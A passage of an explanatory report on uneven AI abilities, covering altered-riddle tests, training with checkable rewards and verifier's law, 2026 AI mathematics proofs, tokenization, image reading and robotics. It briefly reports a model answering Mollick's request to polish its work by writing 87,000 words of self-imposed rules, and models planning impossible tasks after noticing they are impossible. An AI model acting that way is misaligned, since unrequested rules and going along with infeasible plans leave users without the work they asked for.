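| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |

All ten models in this test applied a nonexistent condition more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the questions with a hidden condition, but ranked fourth when scored on the pairs. The models made a similar mistake on the altered riddles, where they answered as if a complication that had been removed were still there.

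The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the human raters. The raters had an advantage because Li and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which at least four out of five raters agreed. A new group of people would probably score a little lower.

Some models still missed the original kind of condition. In the 16 scenarios where an object had to come along, GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. Instructions didn't help much. Li and colleagues tested three instructions on each of four models: think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04.

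The car-wash question has since become famous itself, so a correct answer no longer shows much. In more recent answers collected by the AI company Opper, the model Sonar Pro recommends taking the car and mentions the "AI car wash test" in its explanation. Paired questions also partly solve this problem, because a model that has only memorized "drive" will get the gift-card version wrong.

### How much does memorization explain?

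People also give the familiar answer when it doesn't fit. For Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a survey company put the question to 10,000 people, and only 71.5% correctly said to drive, though that was better than 48 of the 53 models. In the Princeton experiment, people looked for a trick in 11.6% of the near-copies, compared with 49.7% for the models. Models generally make this mistake more often than people, but the best models make it about as rarely.

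Newer models also tend to do better. On the altered riddles, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0%. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains from a test in which 12 models were asked to plan impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and the requests contained many distracting numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized the problem and declined to go along with the request 54.8% of the time, up from 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

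Newer models don't do better on every test, though. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did best on the paired questions, avoided only 14.4% of these traps, fewer than the older DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues selected requests that made models fail, so the percentages don't show how often models fail this way in everyday use. None of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

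The models usually had the knowledge they needed, so memorizing more facts wouldn't have helped. Wu and colleagues went back to cases in which four models had noticed the problem but produced a plan anyway. Asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, each model gave a sound answer in more than 90% of these cases.

Wu and colleagues also found that telling models to check whether a task is feasible raised their scores substantially. This seems to contradict the results of Li and colleagues, but every task in Wu and colleagues' test was impossible, so an instruction that made a model more likely to call any task impossible would also have raised its score. Only a test that pairs possible tasks with impossible ones could show whether the models had become better at telling them apart.

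Recall can't explain how models prove theorems that nobody had proved before, since no text contained the proofs. Practice on thousands of related problems surely helps, as it does for a mathematician, but a model still has to choose and combine methods for a new problem. Recall also can't explain why a model miscounts the mugs in a picture it has never seen.

Memorization better explains high scores on old public tests and confident wrong answers to questions that closely resemble famous ones. In both cases, a model's result on one version of a question poorly predicts its result on another. A test of how hard a task is for a model should therefore include new questions, as well as altered versions of old ones to check that the model changes its answer when the correct answer changes.

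## Why do models do best where answers can be checked automatically?

When a model proves something nobody has proved before, practice explains its success better than memory does. Developers now provide this practice through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which an attempt earns a reward if it passes an automatic check. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy described this as the major new stage of training that year.

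### How the practice works

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at competition mathematics. The developer collects problems with known answers and has the model attempt one of them 16 times. One attempt might use algebra while another starts with small cases. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The training program then adjusts the model's parameters. In one common method, the adjustment follows this rule:

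change in parameters ∝ Σ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ log p(attemptᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the average reward over all 16 attempts, and p(attemptᵢ) is the probability the model gave to that exact sequence of tokens. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to shift the parameters to make the sequence more probable. If four attempts are correct, r̄ is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards each correct attempt with a weight of 0.75 and away from each wrong one with a weight of 0.25.

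Over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to correct answers become more common. Nobody has to identify those habits in advance. Karpathy wrote that models learned this way to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until they had worked something out.

The method is wasteful because the model gets only one score, at the end, for everything it did. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described this in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A model may take hundreds of thousands of steps on a problem, and it learns nothing until it proposes a solution. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects developers to give models a similar signal partway through a task, which would make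 training faster.

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. So it needs problems that it solves at least occasionally, and hard ones can take a huge number of attempts. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A program that takes one second per check can check all 1,000 in 17 minutes, while a lawyer who took an hour for each would need 25 working weeks.

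The effort that practice takes therefore affects models and people differently. Olympiad mathematics is hard for people because it takes unusual talent and years of study, but neither makes an answer harder to check. Many people with no training can make their friends laugh, but no program can reliably tell whether a joke is funny.

### Verifier's law

In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general rule, "verifier's law", in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. The rule is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check, and the table applies them to a formal proof, a legal argument and a joke.

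| Wei's condition | Proof written in Lean | Legal argument | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good | Yes, about correctness | Often not, even among judges | No |
| Checking is fast | Often seconds | Months, if a court has to rule | Seconds, with an audience |
| Many answers can be checked at once | Yes | Only with many lawyers | Only with many listeners |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | Yes, for correctness | Loosely, since a good argument can lose | Loosely |
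| Answers can be ranked from better to worse | No, a proof passes or fails | Roughly | Roughly |

The last condition matters less than the others. Wei points out that averaging many pass-or-fail results also gives a graded score.

People can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is slow, but once a programmer has written a good set of tests, a computer can run them on any number of solutions. Some tasks can't be made easier to check this way. Anyone can invent a diet in a few seconds, but finding out whether it improves people's health takes years. Much laboratory work also has slow feedback.

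Karpathy made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. For a model to practice a task, it must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each one. He compared models with the computers of the 1980s, which took over work such as bookkeeping because programmers could write exact rules for it. A model can learn a task without such rules as long as there is a way to check whether it succeeded. Karpathy wrote that on other tasks, a model has to rely on imitating people or on skills that carry over from what it has practiced.

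Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to check. But he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. If so, the popular benchmarks include almost no hard-to-check tasks, and AI's success on them can't show that such tasks are harder to learn. Narayanan's criticism of Moravec's paradox, that researchers generalize from the tasks they find interesting, applies here too.

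### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a better test because researchers chose its open problems long before anyone trained a language model. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these results fully solve 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%.

One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than the one a standard method gives is NP-hard. This means no fast method can find one unless P equals NP, that is, unless every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

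VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the statement that P and NP differ, had been open since the late 1970s. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes Anthropic's release of a proof in November. OpenAI released its own soon after. The theorem concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square grid of numbers in almost the same way as the better-known determinant, but without the minus signs. The determinant needs relatively few additions and multiplications even for a large grid, but the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

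In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Verifier's law would predict this, but a problem can still be hard to solve when its answers are easy to check. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced no publishable result on roughly nine in ten, even though a computer could have checked a formal proof of any of them.

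### Did models need the checker to find the proofs?

Some systems use automatic checks to search for solutions. Wei describes Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best ones. One task was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. Without a program to score each arrangement, AlphaEvolve would have no basis for choosing which ones to improve.

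OpenAI seems to have produced its October results differently. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service for individuals. OpenAI released Lean versions of many proofs and said it would add others "as we obtain them". Four days later, Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean versions for 42% of the results. For the rest, the model had found an argument in ordinary mathematical language before anyone had a complete formal proof, although it may have used software to check individual steps.

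The kinds of results models produced also suggest that a checker wasn't guiding the search. If models mainly guessed and checked, we would expect most of their results to be counterexamples, which are often the easiest results to check because a single one disproves a rule. Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, and djbinder found that counterexamples were slightly less common among AI results than among mathematicians' results of the past decade.

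Lean matters more for confirming proofs. It can't check whether the theorem, as written in Lean, is the one mathematicians care about, so a person still has to read the statement. But reading only the statement can save a lot of work. One of OpenAI's papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis rules them out, while the theorem's statement in Lean is nine lines long.

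Without an automatic check, mathematicians have to find the errors themselves. By October 10, there had been 3 withdrawals and 14 repairs among OpenAI's proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

Automatic checks probably mattered most in training, before the model saw any of these problems. They needn't have involved Lean, since a program can mark a competition problem by comparing one number with the answer key. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe how the company trained the model, so any estimate of how much checkable rewards contributed to its skill is inferred from how developers generally train such models.

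### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Sutskever thinks these skills carry over poorly. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and learns every standard technique, while the other practices for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so. As an example of narrow skills, he describes a model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

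This is an experienced researcher's analogy, not an experiment, and the models he was describing are more than a year old. But the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows a similar split. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that the proof introduces a strange and completely new construction. She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and its citations were often irrelevant. Lean can check a proof's logic, but it can't check whether a reader will understand the proof.

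DeepSeek ran into the same problem in early 2025 with R1-Zero, a model trained only with automatic rewards after pretraining. It became much better at competition mathematics, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To reduce the mixing, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which a program can measure by counting the words in that language.

Training on problems with checkable answers can still produce abilities that seem very hard to check, such as creativity. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer called two of OpenAI's solutions "deeply creative". They applied one of his favorite techniques to two problems he considered as far apart as possible. Training can reward creativity in mathematics without a program that recognizes it, because an original idea that leads to a correct answer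 earns the same reward as a routine one.

Outside mathematics, the evidence is more anecdotal. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Wharton professor Ethan Mollick describes trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November. He calls it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He writes that its weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors.

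Mollick asked the model to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The model covered all 35 works on Auden's list and used other agents to check its claims against the sources. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was a joyless 15-week course with tests. After he complained, the model made a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered that didn't account for what Auden had said about the poem. The model fixed each problem within minutes once it was pointed out, but hadn't found any of them itself.

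In another project, after the model had produced 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days, Mollick told it to stop making new ones and polish those it had. According to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of his post, it responded by building an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules. This resembles Sutskever's suggestion a year earlier that reinforcement learning might make models too single-minded.

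These are one user's experiences with one model, and Mollick wasn't sure whether the Auden course showed a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or a poor request. A human designer given the same short request might also have produced something dull, but Mollick didn't try this, so there is no human work to compare with the model's.

But Mollick also got good results from a model on work that no program can score, such as writing a business plan. He would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the model's plan at the end of a semester. Skills learned on checkable tasks could carry over to this kind of work. The model's ability could also come from pretraining on business writing, or from training on people's preferences between answers.

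METR's finding that models designed no useful new AI tests fits Mollick's view that judgment lags behind, and comes from several expert reviewers instead of one user. But it doesn't isolate the effect of checkable rewards either. A developer could do that by training a copy of a model only on checkable tasks, then having experts compare the copy with the original on other work without knowing which was which. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest calculating the jaggedness index at several stages of a model's development. They think training on checkable rewards may make models more jagged, but they haven't tested this.

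### Are developers just training for what they value?

Models may do best at mathematics and programming simply because developers work hardest on them. Sutskever said he had heard that every company has teams that create new training tasks, and he suspects they take inspiration from benchmarks so that new models will score well at release. If the resulting skills don't carry over well, models would do better on benchmarks than in ordinary work. According to MarketNews, Karpathy now explains jaggedness by how much attention a task gets in training as well as by how easy it is to check.

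The two explanations are hard to separate because developers choose tasks partly because they are easy to check. Programming is easy to check and very profitable, so its rapid progress fits both. Pure mathematics provides slightly better evidence. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, so profit from using them is unlikely to explain the progress. But mathematics also brings prestige, and developers use it to measure their models. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that the company tests models on open research problems during development and discovered one disproof while evaluating an unreleased model.

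The ARC-AGI-3 games are some evidence that developers' attention matters. The leading models failed almost completely at first and did well eight months later. A program could score the games from the first day, so easier checking doesn't explain the change. Developers may have trained on similar games once the benchmark was public, but models could also have improved in general.

Law would be a good test of verifier's law, because legal work is valuable but hard to check. If developers had spent as much on legal reasoning as on programming and made less progress, that would support verifier's law. Developers don't publish what they spend on each, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

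A developer could separate the two causes with experiments. It could train copies of one model on the same programming problems with the same budget, but make the check give the wrong verdict a fifth of the time for some copies. If those copies improved much less, the quality of the check would have to be the cause, because the task and the spending were the same. The developer could also briefly train a model on a task that is easy to check but has no commercial value, such as an obscure number puzzle. Rapid improvement would mean that the model had been bad at the puzzle mainly because nobody had trained it to solve such puzzles.

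Verifier's law alone can't explain why models miscount coffee mugs. A developer can generate millions of pictures of mugs and know how many are in each, so the answers are as easy to check as sums. Either developers haven't given models enough practice at counting objects in pictures, or something about the way models receive pictures makes that practice less effective.

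## How do tokens and image encoding make simple tasks hard?

A person counting the letters in "strawberry" can look at each one, but a language model receives tokens instead of letters. The encoded image it receives is just as different from the picture a person sees. As a result, some questions that are trivial for people are a different and harder task for a model.

### How a tokenizer splits a word

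A tokenizer is a program that turns text into tokens. Most tokenizers use a method called byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters as tokens. A program finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats the search. For example, "t" and "h" become "th", and later "th" and "e" become "the". The program stops when it has as many tokens as the developer wants, which was about 100,000 for GPT-4. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several, which keeps the input short and saves computation.

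Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The split can change if the word has a capital letter, or a space or bracket in front of it. Sixteen ways of writing the word use 22 different tokens in total. The model receives each token as a number, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. The model has to learn that from its training text, and learn it again for the tokens that make up "STRAWBERRY".

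Counting the r's is therefore more like what a person does after hearing the word, when they have to remember how to spell it. The tokens don't make this impossible. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens:

r's in "strawberry" = r's in "str" + r's in "aw" + r's in "berry" = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

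A model could in principle store the letter counts of each token and add them up. Boman reports no experiments, so this doesn't show that any model works that way.

Models do store a lot of information about spelling, though. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a word's first, last or most frequent letter from the numbers inside 16 open models. For every model, the classifiers did better than they could have using only clues such as the word's length. About 70% of this information was already in the list of numbers that represents each token before the model processes it. Larger models didn't reliably store more of it. But when the researchers asked about a letter, information about the answer built up in the later layers, especially in larger models.

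### Are tokens the whole cause?

If the way a tokenizer splits words were the main cause of these mistakes, models should do worse on words with some splits than on words with others. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested this on seven models, using questions about strings of four to ten characters. The models had to answer with only a number, without written reasoning.

| Question | Example | GPT-4o | Average of seven models |
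|---|---|---|---|
| How many times does a letter occur? | "s" in "mississippi": 4 | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| How many different letters are there? | "balloon": 5 | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| Where does a letter first occur, counting from 0? | "e" in "cheese": 2 | 64.7% | 43.6% |
| Where does a letter last occur, counting from 0? | "n" in "cinnamon": 7 | 63.1% | 32.4% |

The famous strawberry question belongs to the easiest of the four types. GPT-4o's success at counting a letter had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (0.01). The correlation was −0.10 with the word's length and −0.34 with the number of times the letter occurred. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern.

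This is good evidence that the number of pieces hardly matters, but not that tokens are harmless, because every word in the test reached the models as tokens. Guessing may also partly explain the link with the number of times a letter occurs. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small Gemma and Qwen models gave the same count, typically 1, to nearly every letter-counting question. A model that always answers 1 is right only when the letter occurs once.

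Tokens matter more for questions about a letter's position than for questions about its count. GPT-4o's accuracy on position questions fell as the token containing the letter got longer, and no other property that Uzan and Pinter measured predicted its accuracy as well. This makes sense because a model can count a letter by adding up how many times it appears in each token, but to find the letter's position, it has to know the order of the letters inside the token and the length of every token before it.

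Rabe and colleagues tested the effect of spelling more directly by training pairs of small models on the same text in the same order. In one model of each pair, they combined each token's usual list of numbers with a second list computed from its spelling. In the largest pair, with about 800 million parameters, this raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting letters and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. Easier access to the spelling was the only difference, so tokens must be part of the cause, but the model given the spelling information still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong.

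Counting is hard for models even when they don't have to look inside a word. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues asked seven open models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. Some lists contained common words and others random strings, which took about four times as many tokens. All seven models did better on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, scored 70% on common words and 92% on random strings. The random strings were easier to tell apart, which may have helped, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models miscount because there are too many tokens.

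In one comparison, the same Qwen model counted lists of 10 items correctly every time but lists of 11 only 5% of the time, because it tended to answer with a nearby even number such as 12. When the models answered wrongly, a classifier could read the true count from the numbers inside them in 85% to 96% of cases, so they had often computed the right count but failed to output it. None of these models is recent, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes.

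A model has to learn spelling because it receives text as tokens, which is also much of the reason it makes mistakes about where letters are. The errors that increase with the number of things to count seem to come mostly from difficulty with counting itself.

Some errors come purely from tokens. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) asked open models to replace marked words in news articles with other words. Sometimes a model replaced a word's token with different tokens that spell the same word, such as "un", "bel" and "ievable" for "unbelievable", so the text didn't change. When the researchers blocked those alternative tokens, the models often made a real replacement. They could do the task, but they had treated two token sequences for the same word as two different words.

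### Spelling the word out

The easiest remedy is for the model to write the word one letter at a time before answering. Each letter then becomes its own token, which the model can refer back to. If the model also writes a running total next to each r, it only has to add one each time.

Running code is even more reliable. The Python command `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3 because Python works on characters, not tokens. The model only has to copy the word correctly, but it can also get that wrong. If someone asks about "strawberrry", with an extra r, and the model corrects the spelling in the command, the program will return 3 instead of 4.

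By November 2025, according to Rabe and colleagues, the leading models answered the standard strawberry question correctly. Within a few attempts, the researchers still found variants that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini got wrong, such as questions about misspelled or invented words. Because they selected the failures, the examples don't show how often the models made mistakes. They also saw signs that developers had trained models on the strawberry question, which makes it as poor a test as the car-wash question is now.

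Those models are a year old, and today's best models probably have little trouble with letters. On Google DeepMind's test of easy questions, the best models rarely failed on a single try, and most of the wrong answers involved pictures.

### How a model receives a picture

Software first cuts the picture into small squares called patches, which might be 16 pixels wide and 16 pixels high. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. Each pixel has three numbers, for its red, green and blue brightness, so each patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A typical image encoder, the part of the system that processes pictures, starts by turning each patch into a new list of numbers:

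v = W × p + e

Here p is the list of 768 numbers, W is a grid of weights the encoder has learned, and e records where the patch was in the picture. Further layers combine information from different patches. The language model then processes the resulting lists much like tokens.

Many systems shrink large pictures or merge neighboring patches to save computing, which can remove detail. The encoder also learns to keep whatever helped during training, which often uses pictures with captions. A caption might mention a tangle of colored wires, but it will hardly ever describe where the red wire crosses the blue one, so the encoder gets little training in preserving that kind of detail.

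Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *BabyVision* that models fail at many visual tasks because they compress shapes into language. Asked to find the puzzle piece that fits a gap, Google's Gemini 3 Pro described one option as having a "shoulder" and another a narrow "neck", and then chose the wrong piece. A person can compare the outlines without describing them.

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that cutting a picture into patches is another cause, because it breaks up continuous lines. A model following one line would then easily jump to another where they cross.

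Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the models' mistakes and didn't test them by changing the encoder. One of Chen and colleagues' results also suggests that language isn't the only obstacle. They had image generators answer by drawing on the pictures instead of using words, for example by tracing the way through a maze. The best generator got 18.3% right overall and solved none of the mazes. These were different systems from the ones that answered in words, so the comparison is rough.

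### Tests of easy pictures

BabyVision and KidVis both appeared in January 2026. In November, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, published a larger test with newer models.

| Test | Typical tasks | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | Following a line, matching a shadow, counting blocks | 94.1% (16 adults) | Gemini 3 Pro, 49.7% |
| KidVis | Reading a clock, assembling a jigsaw, finding a hidden shape | 95.3% (three children aged 6 to 7) | GPT-5, 67.3% |
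| HumanSightBench | Counting objects, reading text, recognizing mirrored patterns | Three people solved every question | GPT-6 Astra, 65.6% with three tries |

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of their questions to groups of children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 from one school. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. On the full test, the adults always counted the blocks in a three-dimensional pile correctly, while the best model was correct 20.5% of the time.

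Expectations cause some of the mistakes. In KidVis, models often gave the normal number of legs for an animal that had an extra one. One picture in HumanSightBench has a speech bubble containing the misspelled word "cirto". Four models each tried to read it three times and answered "Grito", the Spanish word for a shout, every time. o1 made similar mistakes on ciphers whose answers were improbable text.

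The 65.6% score on HumanSightBench is hard to interpret. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, so the score doesn't show how often models misread everyday pictures. It is also generous, because a model got credit for a question if at least one of its three tries was correct. Some questions are easy only for a patient person. One asks how many rings in a picture have the same color as a marked ring. The answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121.

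The test does allow a comparison between two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% |
| Following lines | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognizing mirrored patterns | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |

Part of this gap could come from how Su and colleagues chose the questions. If they used GPT-5.6 Sol to decide which questions were too easy, its score would be artificially low. Still, a rise from 28% to 84% on following lines is very large. If GPT-6 Astra receives pictures as patches, as nearly all such models do, then patches don't permanently prevent models from following lines. This suggests that earlier models lacked practice or were less capable.

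Counting has improved much less. GPT-6 Astra had the highest counting score of the eight models, at 27.5%, and counting was the weakest ability on average. Models also miscount lists of words, which involve no images, so better image encoding alone may not solve the problem.

### Reading clocks

Clock reading shows how fast one of these gaps can close. In September 2025, Alek Safar released ClockBench, a test of 180 clock faces. Five people read the clocks correctly 89.1% of the time, while the best of 11 models managed 13.3%. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that the typical error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. The weakest models did about as well as random guessing.

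Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a top model score of 50.1% for reading clocks. Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026) reports that the best model had reached 66.7% by September 2026. The gap between people and the best model shrank from about 76 percentage points to 22 in a year. That model still misread a third of the clocks, about three times the human error rate.

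Several problems made clocks hard for models to read. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* found that models read a dial almost perfectly when the pointer's tip reached the labels, but did much worse when it stopped short of them. The hour hand on most clocks stops well short of the numbers, so a model has to work out where the hand would point if it were longer.

Models also tend to read clocks as 10:10, a familiar time because clocks in advertisements usually show it. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that GPT-5 answered 10:10 for more than 20% of the real clocks in the paper's test, although few of them showed that time.

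Written reasoning didn't reliably help. On an older leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the version of Qwen3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, while the version that reasons first scored 14.4%. On BabyVision, the reasoning version did slightly better, scoring 22.2% against 19.5%. Reasoning can help a model use what it has seen, but it can't recover the angle of the hour hand if the encoder has lost it.

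Image generators have the opposite task of drawing a clock that shows a given time. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) tested them on scenes with three clocks. All three clocks were right in 34% of the pictures when the instructions gave the times in digits, and in 75% when the instructions included a drawing of a dial with the hands in place. The times were the same in both versions, so much of the failure came from turning digits into angles.

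### What a change of format shows

A model can fail a question because of the form it comes in, and such a failure is weak evidence about how well the model reasons. A tester can check whether the form or the reasoning was at fault by giving the model the same problem in another form. In DeepMind's neon-sign question, for example, the tester could type out the letters and their colors instead of showing the picture. If the model then listed the right colors, it must have misread the sign. If it still failed, the problem would be in finding the third letter of each word or in keeping track of the list.

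The form of the answer can also matter. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), researchers told models to write a count as four separate digits, so that 11 would be "0 0 1 1". Three of the four small models the researchers ran themselves wrote "0 0 0 11" instead. A strict checker would mark that wrong even though the model gave a count of 11. Setup can matter for the best models too, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

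Changing the format works better for text than for pictures. A program can count letters exactly because a computer stores text as characters. A picture of mugs isn't stored as separate objects, so a program that counts the mugs without steam has to recognize mugs and steam first, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model.

Tools that let a model crop, enlarge or measure a picture help only if the model looks in the right place and understands what it finds. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models such tools for 161 questions about scientific images, and the best model scored 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% and 59%). The questions also require scientific interpretation, so not all the failures are visual.

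If a model has only pictures to work from, failing to read them limits what it can do, whatever the cause. A model that misreads a pressure gauge in a photograph can't safely be left to monitor that gauge. But replacing the gauge with a sensor that sends the pressure as a number would solve the problem without any change to the model.

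## Why are physical and hands-on skills hard to learn from text?

With a sensor, a model doesn't have to read a gauge in a photograph, but somebody still has to close the valve if the pressure is too high. Most adults could do that without thinking. A language model can't, even though it can explain in detail how valves work.

This weakness has three common explanations, which people often treat as one. A model has no body, its training data contains very little recorded movement or touch, and nobody has written down some of what skilled people know. Icing a cake involves all three problems, but they don't always occur together. The instructions for a flat-pack bookcase put everything in writing, but following them still takes hands. A model can learn to recognize faces without a body, from a large collection of labeled photographs, even though hardly anyone can explain how they recognize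 a friend's face.

The lack of a body and the lack of skill also need different solutions. A robot gives a model a body, but the model still has to learn how hard to squeeze an icing bag.

### Knowing more than people can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." Tacit knowledge is skill that people usually learn by practice and cannot fully put into words. A cyclist can stay upright without being able to say which way to turn the handlebars when the bicycle starts to tip.

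In 2014, the economist David Autor named this idea Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Programmers need exact rules to automate a task, so computers replaced people mainly in routine office and factory work. They replaced far fewer managers, whose work takes judgment and persuasion, and far fewer cleaners, who have to adapt to each room. Routine jobs often paid middling wages, so employment shifted towards the best-paid and worst-paid work.

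His argument doesn't apply to a model that learns from examples. Strong Go players often can't explain why a move looks right, but DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from large numbers of earlier games, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle to machine learning only when there are too few useful examples. A list of moves is a complete record of a game of Go, but a video of a potter shows only where the hands go, not how hard they press. Most potters have also never made a video.

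### Giving a model a body

In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, to get a robot dog to do a series of tasks. The team that could use Claude completed more tasks, and worked faster, than the team with only the internet. Claude Opus 4.1, the company's best model at the time, couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck trying to connect to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could do everything the teams had managed, with no human help and about 20 times faster than the fastest team.

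Connecting to a robot is a software problem, so some of this improvement probably came from better programming rather than a better grasp of movement. Ilie and colleagues write that models are far from having solved robotics.

How much a model can do with a robot depends heavily on how it controls the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller, a separate program that has already learned to turn commands into joint movements. A language model's success with a robot is therefore partly due to the controller. People divide the work in a similar way, since someone who decides to cross a room doesn't choose the angle of each knee.

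Some failures seem to happen because a model doesn't use a fact it has, rather than because it lacks a body or the relevant text. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese account of a test with simulated robots, describes a model that recognized a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to carry it. When the researchers added an instruction to hold the pot by its handles, the model lifted it steadily with both hands. Its training data must have included many pots with handles, so it seems to have had the relevant fact and not used it, as with the car-wash question.

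In the same test, four leading language models did better than dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than one of those robot models at general handling, such as opening doors and pouring.

### How much data robots learn from

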